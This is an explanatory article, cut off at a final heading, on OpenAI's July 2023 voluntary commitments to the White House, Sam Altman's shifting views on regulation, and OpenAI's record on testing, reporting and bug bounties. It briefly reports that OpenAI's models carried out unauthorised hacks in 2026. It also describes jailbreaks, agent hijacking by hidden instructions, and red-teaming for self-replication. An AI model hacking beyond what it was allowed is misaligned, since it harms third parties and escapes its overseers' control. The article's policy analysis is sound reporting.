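# Sam Altman at the White House in 2023 and OpenAI's voluntary AI commitments

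## What happened at the White House in May and July 2023, and what did OpenAI promise?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 4 May 2023 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. On 21 July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about how they would test, secure, label and report on their AI models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments.

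The promises were voluntary because the United States had no federal law written for systems like ChatGPT. President Joe Biden's administration had issued two sets of guidance, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, but neither was legally binding. The European Union was slightly further along. *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023) reported that the EU's 2021 draft AI law had barely mentioned chatbots and that negotiators were scrambling to add them.

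### The meeting of 4 May

Harris hosted the meeting in the Roosevelt Room, according to *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023* (Kane, 2023). The four executives who came were Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Ten people attended for the government, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser. Biden dropped by to tell the executives that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them.

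The White House readout lists three topics of discussion: the need for companies to be more open with policymakers and the public about their systems, the need to be able to evaluate whether the systems are safe and work as intended, and the need to secure them against attack. The executives, including Altman, agreed that more work was needed on safeguards. The only commitment recorded in the readout was to "continue engaging with the Administration".

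The White House announced a more concrete promise the same day, but the companies had made it before the meeting. OpenAI and six other developers had agreed to let the public test their models that August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) calls this an "independent commitment". Its *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023) shows that officials told reporters about it the day before the meeting. Three of the developers, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI, had no one at the meeting. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told O'Brien and Boak that the event could be a novel way to test for risks, though perhaps less thorough than a prolonged audit.

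### The announcement of 21 July

Eleven weeks later, in the same room, Biden announced the voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Altman was not there. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, represented the company, according to the official list of attendees that Smith (2023) passed on to the press in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*. Altman's absence was not unusual, since Google, Meta and Microsoft also sent presidents, and only Amodei returned of the four executives at the May meeting. Biden spoke for five and a half minutes, said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight, and left without answering questions.

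OpenAI's statement that day came from Anna Makanju, its vice president for global affairs, rather than from Altman. She said that governments were considering new laws for highly capable AI and that the commitments added "specific and concrete practices" to that discussion. OpenAI published her statement with the full text of the commitments.

### The eight commitments

The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It sorts the commitments under safety (the first two), security (the next two) and trust (the last four). For OpenAI they came to this:

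1. OpenAI would put each major new model through red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful or unintended things. Both its own staff and independent experts would take part. They would give significant attention to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, to hacking, to what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems, to whether it can copy itself, and to bias.
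2. It would "work toward" sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. To that end it would set up or join a forum for common safety standards.
3. It would protect the model weights of unreleased models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. OpenAI would restrict access to staff whose jobs required it, keep the weights in a secure environment, and run a programme to detect threats from insiders.
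4. It would reward outsiders for finding weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour by the model. It could do so through prizes or contests, or by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws.
5. It would develop ways for users to tell that audio or visual content is AI-made. It could use a watermark (a visible or hidden signal in the content itself), provenance data (information attached to the file that records which tool made or changed it), or both. It would also build a tool for checking whether a given piece of content came from its own system.
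6. It would publish a report with every significant new model, covering the safety tests, the important limitations, the effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. OpenAI's name for such a report is a system card.
7. It would give priority to research on societal risks. Here the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children.
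8. It would support the use of advanced AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support efforts to train workers and students and to help citizens understand the technology.

These promises vary considerably in how tightly they constrain a company. Anyone can check whether OpenAI published a report with a new model. The rules on access to model weights are also specific, but outsiders cannot see whether the company follows them. The seventh commitment is so general that it is hard to imagine a company clearly breaking it. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so to grade the signatories they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

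The fifth commitment has the most exceptions. It excludes text, content that nobody would mistake for real, and the default voices of AI assistants. It also covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, and it sets no deadline for developing one. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of notes by researchers at the think tank Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers called the omission of text a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems at the time mostly produced text. He added that determined users can generally defeat watermarks by editing the content.

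A larger gap is that OpenAI promised to test its models and report on the tests, but no result, however bad, would oblige it to hold a model back. Ee and O'Brien pointed this out soon after the announcement in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They also noted that the companies hadn't said how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. OpenAI later wrote its own release rules in the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which sets out how it tests models for catastrophic risks before release. OpenAI can revise these rules.

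### How far the promises bind

Three features of the text settle most of what it can demand of OpenAI.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the models that new ones must surpass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) interprets this to mean only the next generation of models. So on the day OpenAI signed, the promises about models did not cover GPT-4, its strongest product. Tim Fist observed in the CNAS notes that they also would not cover later systems of only equal ability or, apparently, narrow, specialised systems. Promises that mention no model, such as joining a forum or supporting education, are not limited in this way.

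The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it means the time of each release, OpenAI could release a new model outside the commitments whenever a rival had already released a better one. The list of named models favours the first reading, and OpenAI's conduct has tended to fit it too. In its *GPT‑4o System Card*, from August 2024, OpenAI described publication as "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House", although it also reported that GPT-4o only matched the earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code.

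The White House changed this clause within two months. On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the best model of "the company making the commitment". The White House probably made the change because a company well behind GPT-4 could have signed the July wording and gone years without releasing a model that it covered. The September text is weaker in other places. For example, it makes red-teaming subject to privacy law and contractual obligations, and asks for attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model. OpenAI signed the July text, which the September text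 does not amend. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause does not specify whose regulations count, or whether a law on some of the issues would end the promises on the rest.

Finally, the text provides for no auditor, no deadlines and no penalty. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* (2023) that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House itself called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, which would need new laws and enforcement.

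### First reactions

Supporters mostly based their case on what was politically possible. Brandie Nonnecke, then at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest case in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023). She argued that party politics so often blocks American technology law that voluntary promises might be the strongest step available. She added that a statute forcing companies to open their models and data to outsiders could also fail in court. She cited *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which judges ruled that a Maryland law compelled speech by making online platforms publish information about political advertisements, and struck it down.

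Nonnecke also saw a way to enforce the commitments. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it could use the promised tests and reports as evidence. This depends on the agency choosing to act and on the companies writing candid reports. Nonnecke conceded that the companies had strong financial reasons to write flattering ones.

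The CNAS researchers were more positive about the list of signatories than about the text. Fist thought the promises meaningful because the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier models. He wanted ways for companies to prove that they had kept their word, especially on security, where measures that comply on paper can fall far short of what is needed. Paul Scharre called the commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules. He saw a gaping hole in a line of the accompanying fact sheet that said companies would release model weights "only when intended" and after considering the security risks. Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

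Critics questioned how the companies would be held accountable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wrote in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and that Congress and regulators had to set enforceable limits. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023), analysts from the think tank New America, gave the companies some credit for reasonably detailed statements of intent, but found the text "vague or incomplete" on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They proposed target dates, independent audits and consequences that companies would agree on in advance with civil society groups. They warned that without these, the exercise could be "little more than a self-governance thought experiment".

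Both camps wanted legislation, and they disagreed mainly about whether the commitments made companies do anything they would not have done anyway. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, a White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo "in some cases", which implies that in others they would not. Companies already had reason to protect model weights, for example, because a model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, as Fist noted. OpenAI had also published a system card for GPT-4 and opened a bug bounty before July. The critics therefore had the stronger argument about novelty. But a company is easier to criticise for dropping a practice it has publicly promised to keep, so the commitments have some value even where they asked for nothing new.

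### Do the commitments still stand?

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that went further than the July promises in one respect. It required companies building the most powerful models to share details about them with the government before release, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on taking office in January 2025, according to The Star's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025). The July commitments predated the order and did not depend on it, and Wang and colleagues write that they "were not undone".

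After Trump's election victory in November 2024, a reporter asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their pledges, for FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI did not answer the question. Its spokesperson said the company was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to two posts by Altman, one of which congratulated Trump.

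In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaffirmed the promises the company had made at two international AI summits, at Bletchley in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. It did not mention the White House, but it seems to draw on the July text. Its description of system cards follows the sixth July commitment almost word for word, and the cards it lists as published "since signing the voluntary commitments" include two, for DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's vision features, that came out before the Bletchley summit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, has also copied an undated OpenAI safety page on which the company says that it "has made voluntary commitments to the US government". OpenAI neither withdrew the July promises nor renewed them by name in any of these statements. Anthropic was more explicit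 about its 2023 commitments. It deleted them from its website, and its co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still meant to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

A law may also have ended the commitments by replacing them. The best American candidate is California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, explain how they secure unreleased weights, and release a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must also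 report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act carries civil penalties, which the July commitments never had.

SB 53 overlaps heavily with the promises on testing, weights and public reporting. But it defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so it leaves out bias, which the July text mentions repeatedly. It also doesn't require watermarks or bug bounties. It is hard to say the act covers "substantially the same issues" unless the clause applies to each promise separately, so that each one lapses when a law covers it.

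The EU's AI Act is a closer match in content. It requires adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose models, and machine-readable marking of AI-made content. OpenAI has signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice, and the act takes full effect in August 2027, according to CIO Dive. But the act governs what companies do in the European market. OpenAI made its July promise to the American government, in a document that referred to future American legislation, so it would be odd for a foreign law to release the company from it.

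OpenAI itself implied in July 2026 that there was no federal framework. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer welcomed frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois, and wrote that "a federal framework remains essential". None arrived that autumn either. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed another voluntary agreement at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. On the most natural reading of the duration clause, then, OpenAI's promises of July 2023 are still in effect.

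## What has Altman said about the commitments and about voluntary rules?

After the meeting of 4 May 2023, reporters asked Altman whether the companies agreed about regulation. He replied, "we're surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen" (Bose and Shepardson, 2023, *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*). His reply did not specify what needed to happen, but he gave the Senate a much fuller answer twelve days later.

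### The Senate testimony of May 2023

On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing in *Transcript*. In his opening statement, Altman called government intervention "critical" for increasingly powerful models. He suggested combining licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. He also said that companies had their own responsibility "no matter what Congress does".

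Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Second, he proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Third, he proposed requiring audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who would check whether the model met the standards.

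Senator Lindsey Graham wanted the agency to be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, and Altman said that this should "clearly" be among its powers. Montgomery, who represented the other company at the hearing, did not want a new agency. She thought that existing regulators could do most of the regulating and that the rules should cover particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Marcus, the industry's critic, was closer to Altman's position and wanted a safety review like the one that the Food and Drug Administration carries out for medicines.

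Altman also set limits on his support for licensing. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, he said that he did not want one for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and he said this might take a long time. For now, he favoured a simpler rule requiring clear labels on AI-generated images.

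Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to define it by what a model can do. He gave two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate what people believe or how they behave, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. Under his proposal, smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

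Later that month Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. It would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how far companies could deploy their systems. As a first step, companies "could voluntarily agree" to start doing some of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries could then implement those requirements.

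### July 2023 and after

The July commitments fit the first step of that plan well. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would keep investing in research that could "help inform regulation", such as ways of assessing dangerous capabilities. The announcement quoted Makanju rather than Altman.

The commitments include only part of what Altman had asked for in his Senate testimony. Both include testing for self-replication. Altman had asked for independent audits, but the companies agreed to red-teaming with help from outside experts, which is weaker because those experts don't certify that a model has met a standard. He had also asked for tests that a model must pass, but the companies agreed only to run tests and report on them. The commitments don't include the licence he had proposed. They are still consistent with his position at the time, since he had described voluntary steps as a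 beginning and had said that the licence was for later models.

He was still making that argument in November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board briefly removed him as chief executive. According to Fortune (2023), he said the technology of the time did not need heavy regulation, but "collective global supervision" might be wise once a model could match the output of a whole company, and later of a whole country. He found this message hard to get across. He did not want policymakers to ignore present harms, target start-ups and open-source models, or favour leaders such as OpenAI through "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

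### The 20% computing pledge

People often confuse the White House commitments with a promise OpenAI made sixteen days earlier, on 5 July 2023. The company set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Compute means computing power, the scarcest resource in AI research.

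The White House had no part in this pledge. The July commitments contain no figure for computing power, and OpenAI's announcement of them does not mention the 20%. The seventh commitment comes closest, with a general promise to advance safety research.

By May 2024 the superalignment team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team's work, Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

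Altman returned to the pledge in a social media post on 1 August 2024, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". But the July 2023 pledge was for one research problem, while the new wording could cover any work the company chose to classify as safety, including routine testing of products before release. The original pledge was also for a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller part of the total as the company grew. The new commitment seems to be for a share of whatever OpenAI has, which could be far more. Altman's post did not address reports that the original team had not received the promised computing power.

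### The Senate testimony of May 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", alongside witnesses from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre operator CoreWeave. He said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model. TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI 'Freedom,' Less Regulation* quotes him on whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The July 2023 commitments had named NIST's risk management framework as an example of the shared standards that companies would develop and adopt.

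Reporters noticed the change at once. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that the hearing marked "a notable shift in posture" for Altman and some other industry leaders. Fortune (2025) contrasted his warnings against slowing American AI down with his earlier proposal for a federal agency to license and audit models. A second Fortune (2025) report on the hearing remarked on how little he now said about safety. The senators hardly challenged him on his change in position, and he offered no real defence of it.

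### The executive order of June 2026

Voluntary rules became central to American policy again a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which alarmed officials. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Claims Journal (2026), it gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models were advanced enough for a government review. Companies could then choose to submit such a model up to 30 days before its public release, and the order specifies that the framework is not a mandatory licence.

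On the same day, Altman posted that the order "gets the balance right". The Miami Herald reported that he wrote that the United States should lead by building the best models, making sure they were safe and giving cyber tools to trusted defenders. The newspaper also cited a report in The Hill that OpenAI was among the companies that had worked with the White House on the order. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also commented on a draft of the review process, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*.

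OpenAI still wanted more than the order provided. Ground News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, a page of collected news summaries, describes a policy paper in which the company asked for mandatory federal evaluations of advanced models. According to the headline, the company did not want the government to have to approve the models. Altman was more guarded in person on a visit to Washington that summer. He did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting, but said it was important that the government be able to test models with new levels of capability, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*.

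The administration went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) doubted that this secrecy would give the public much confidence, particularly as OpenAI had just confirmed that its models had hacked another company, and questioned how the government would enforce a voluntary process. The secrecy makes the order a step back from the July 2023 commitments, which were vague but public, so anyone could complain when a company fell short of them.

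In September, Altman defended voluntary government review at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that the government had reviewed OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model, the first the company had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. Altman called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He expected working closely with government safety institutes to become more important as models improved.

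In the same interview, Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his first testimony in 2023: "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something." He said this didn't happen because the technology moved quickly, it was difficult to regulate the right things without slowing innovation, and it is generally difficult to get Congress to do anything big.

### California's law and the September 2026 pact

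With no federal law expected soon, OpenAI turned to the states. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* reported in June that the company wanted several key states to pass uniform laws that would together work as a national framework. In August, OpenAI backed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports, eleven months after the state enacted it. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked California to expand the law to include monitoring models while companies are still developing them.

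The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" followed on 29 September. Brockman signed it for OpenAI, which agreed with the five other developers to establish voluntary standards for the industry. Duball's report on the signing described the commitments as "morally binding", but they have no legal force. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pact falls short of what some AI leaders want. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could require tests and audits and block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet its safety standards.

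A few days later, on Politico's *Decoded* podcast, an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI's view of new rules differed from Anthropic's. He answered that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom to use it. He would not give those up for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected people to do far more good than harm with the technology. He said severe limits on access would also be dangerous, because they would deny people power over their own future. But he said society should accept only "bounded risks" that it understands and refuse "the really catastrophic risk".

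This position is coherent, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a risk is bounded. Under the voluntary arrangements that Altman has praised, the company decides. The question was awkward at the time because OpenAI's models had carried out more than one unauthorised hack that summer.

### Did Altman change his mind?

The main argument that Altman reversed his position concerns government approval before release. In 2023 he asked for licences that depended on passing safety tests, and for a regulator that could stop a company from operating by withdrawing its licence. Such licences are a form of government approval. In 2025 he called mandatory approval disastrous, and in 2026 he said that a purely voluntary review struck the right balance.

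Altman's position can be read as consistent because of the limits he set in 2023. He told Hirono that licensing was not meant for the models of the day, told Ossoff that small developers should face lighter rules, and repeated in November that heavy regulation could wait. On this reading, he has always wanted light federal rules for the few strongest models, and critics have overlooked the conditions he attached to his licensing proposal.

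That defence was reasonable for a while, but it has become weaker as the models have improved. The examples Altman gave Ossoff were specific capabilities, well short of AGI. By September 2026 OpenAI had itself rated a model "critical" for cyber capability, and Altman was telling Axios that "much, much, much more capable models" would come soon. If licensing was meant for dangerous future systems, he should have been asking for it by then. Instead he was content with a review that any company could decline.

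His point about Congress explains why OpenAI would sign voluntary agreements when no law existed, but not why he argued against mandatory approval in front of a Senate committee whose members could have helped write a law requiring it.

However, OpenAI now supports a California statute with civil penalties and has asked for federal evaluations that companies could not refuse, so Altman has not simply moved from binding rules to voluntary ones. His 2023 plan gave a federal agency the power to block a model's release, while his later statements leave that decision to the company that built the model. Amodei's proposal now looks more like the one Altman took to the Senate in 2023 than Altman's own position does.

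Axios notes that critics also make the opposite complaint, that OpenAI and Anthropic's support for some regulation could help the leading labs and make it harder for smaller rivals to keep up. Both criticisms can be true. A large company can easily write safety frameworks and incident reports, and loses little if the law requires them of everyone. It would lose much more if a regulator could hold back its next model. OpenAI's present position is what one would expect from a company that had made this calculation, although Altman could also hold it sincerely, having watched Congress fail to pass even a basic framework in three years.

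## Did OpenAI keep its promises on testing, security and public reporting?

Judging by its documents, OpenAI has kept these promises better than any other signatory. But its own staff and outside researchers have described work that was weaker than the documents suggest, and in 2026 the company admitted that it had missed early signs of a serious security failure.

### The 2025 scorecard

Wang and colleagues made the fullest assessment. They took each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from a phrase in the official text. The three indicators for red-teaming were whether a company tested its models with its own staff, whether it also used outside experts, and whether the tests covered all the dangers listed in the text. The researchers then searched the public documents of all 16 signatories for evidence up to 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator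 and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, and all four settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, the highest score. Anthropic came second with 80%, the average was about 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did red-teaming that covered every listed danger, and only they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before and after release.

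OpenAI missed five indicators:

- **Insider threats.** The researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect them.
- **Limitations.** The system card for o1, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, discussed safety problems but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.
- **Appropriate uses.** OpenAI's usage policies listed what people must not do with its models, but not what the models were suitable for.
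- **Trust and safety teams.** OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team.
- **Public understanding.** OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, which the researchers thought too narrow to count. No company earned this point.

OpenAI met two of the three indicators for protecting model weights. It had described a secure research environment and a system for controlling which staff could reach sensitive resources, including weights. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which includes the full marks Palantir received by default because it does not build frontier models.

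The five misses vary in seriousness. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything, so OpenAI could have had an insider-threat programme and sensibly not disclosed it. But it had promised to publish its models' limitations and appropriate uses. If Wang and colleagues read the documents correctly, those two omissions are breaches, though fairly small ones.

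The high marks also need some caution. The researchers wanted each company to control its own score, so they used only what companies had published about themselves and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. As a result, the score measures disclosure more than conduct. For the vaguest promises, they also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research by writing its Preparedness Framework, and closing its superalignment team in May 2024 did not count against it.

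### One week to test GPT-4o

A dispute over GPT-4o shows how much this method can leave out. The model, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

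OpenAI did not deny that the tests had taken a week. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said this was long enough to complete them but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team had practised beforehand and had lined up human evaluators in several cities. In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

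Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had "cut corners" on safety. She said that to comply with the White House commitments, the company had run extensive internal and external tests and had initially held back some multimedia features. She also promised more time for testing in future.

In the reply, Held treated GPT-4o as covered by the commitments, and OpenAI did the same in the model's system card that August. Because OpenAI had used the commitments to defend this launch, it would have trouble arguing later that they did not apply to similar models.

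The first commitment sets no minimum length for testing, and OpenAI tested the model with both staff and outsiders, so the episode shows a weak effort but not a breach. The fallback plan is good evidence that the tests could have changed what OpenAI released, and even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. The party is less worrying than the team's warning to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. That group advises the company's leaders on whether the risks call for changes, which it can't do well in a hurry.

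### The one-year reviews and the bug bounty

Two publications reviewed the commitments in July 2024, a year after they were made. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, the companies had made progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research. There was less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, and public reporting.

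Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies for the website AI Lab Watch, said most of them were technically meeting most commitments, but often with weak measures. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they were testing for. His claim was too broad in OpenAI's case, because the company published results in its system cards, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's own account of how well it had done the tests.

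Stein-Perlman's most specific complaint about OpenAI was that its bug bounty excluded problems with its models. OpenAI had deliberately excluded them when it opened the bounty in April 2023. *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of a story in The Verge, quotes OpenAI's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair point about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because fixing one may leave many others that work. But three months later OpenAI signed a text saying that companies should reward people for reporting weaknesses such as "unsafe behaviors".

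Stein-Perlman thought that the fourth commitment was worded vaguely enough for such a bounty to comply anyway, but that the bounty left out much of what made the commitment useful for AI safety. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment, saying it had expanded the bounty to include model issues. They cited an OpenAI document from 2023, which is hard to reconcile with what Stein-Perlman found in 2024.

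OpenAI has since filled most of this gap. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to apply for a contest to find one prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a later version of this contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

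In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. For example, it pays for ways of hijacking an AI agent with hidden instructions if the attack works at least half the time and makes the agent do something harmful or leak a user's data. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents. The public program still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take specific steps to fix them. Rewards have also grown, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

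OpenAI therefore complies with the fourth commitment today. But it opened its public scheme for reporting safety problems 32 months after making the promise, and researchers who find the most dangerous jailbreaks must still work under a confidentiality agreement.

### Late system cards and shorter tests

The sixth commitment, on public reporting, should be the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether OpenAI has published a system card. OpenAI's record became less consistent after 2023. It launched GPT-4o about three months before publishing the system card in August 2024. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, about three weeks before publishing the system card.

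In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one. This was a narrower reading of the commitments than OpenAI had used for GPT-4o. It would give OpenAI a reasonable excuse, but the text better supports a reading that covers every later model stronger than GPT-4, and under that reading OpenAI broke its promise. The late cards are less serious because the text sets no deadline, though a safety report is much less useful to the public when people have already been using the model for weeks or months.

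The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could explain some of the change, since a computer can run a fixed set of questions quickly. But automation is less help to human testers looking for unforeseen dangers, and the first commitment asks for independent experts. The report came less than a year after Held had promised more time. OpenAI was still formally meeting the commitment, but the evidence suggests its effort was weak, as with GPT-4o.

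### Government testing before release

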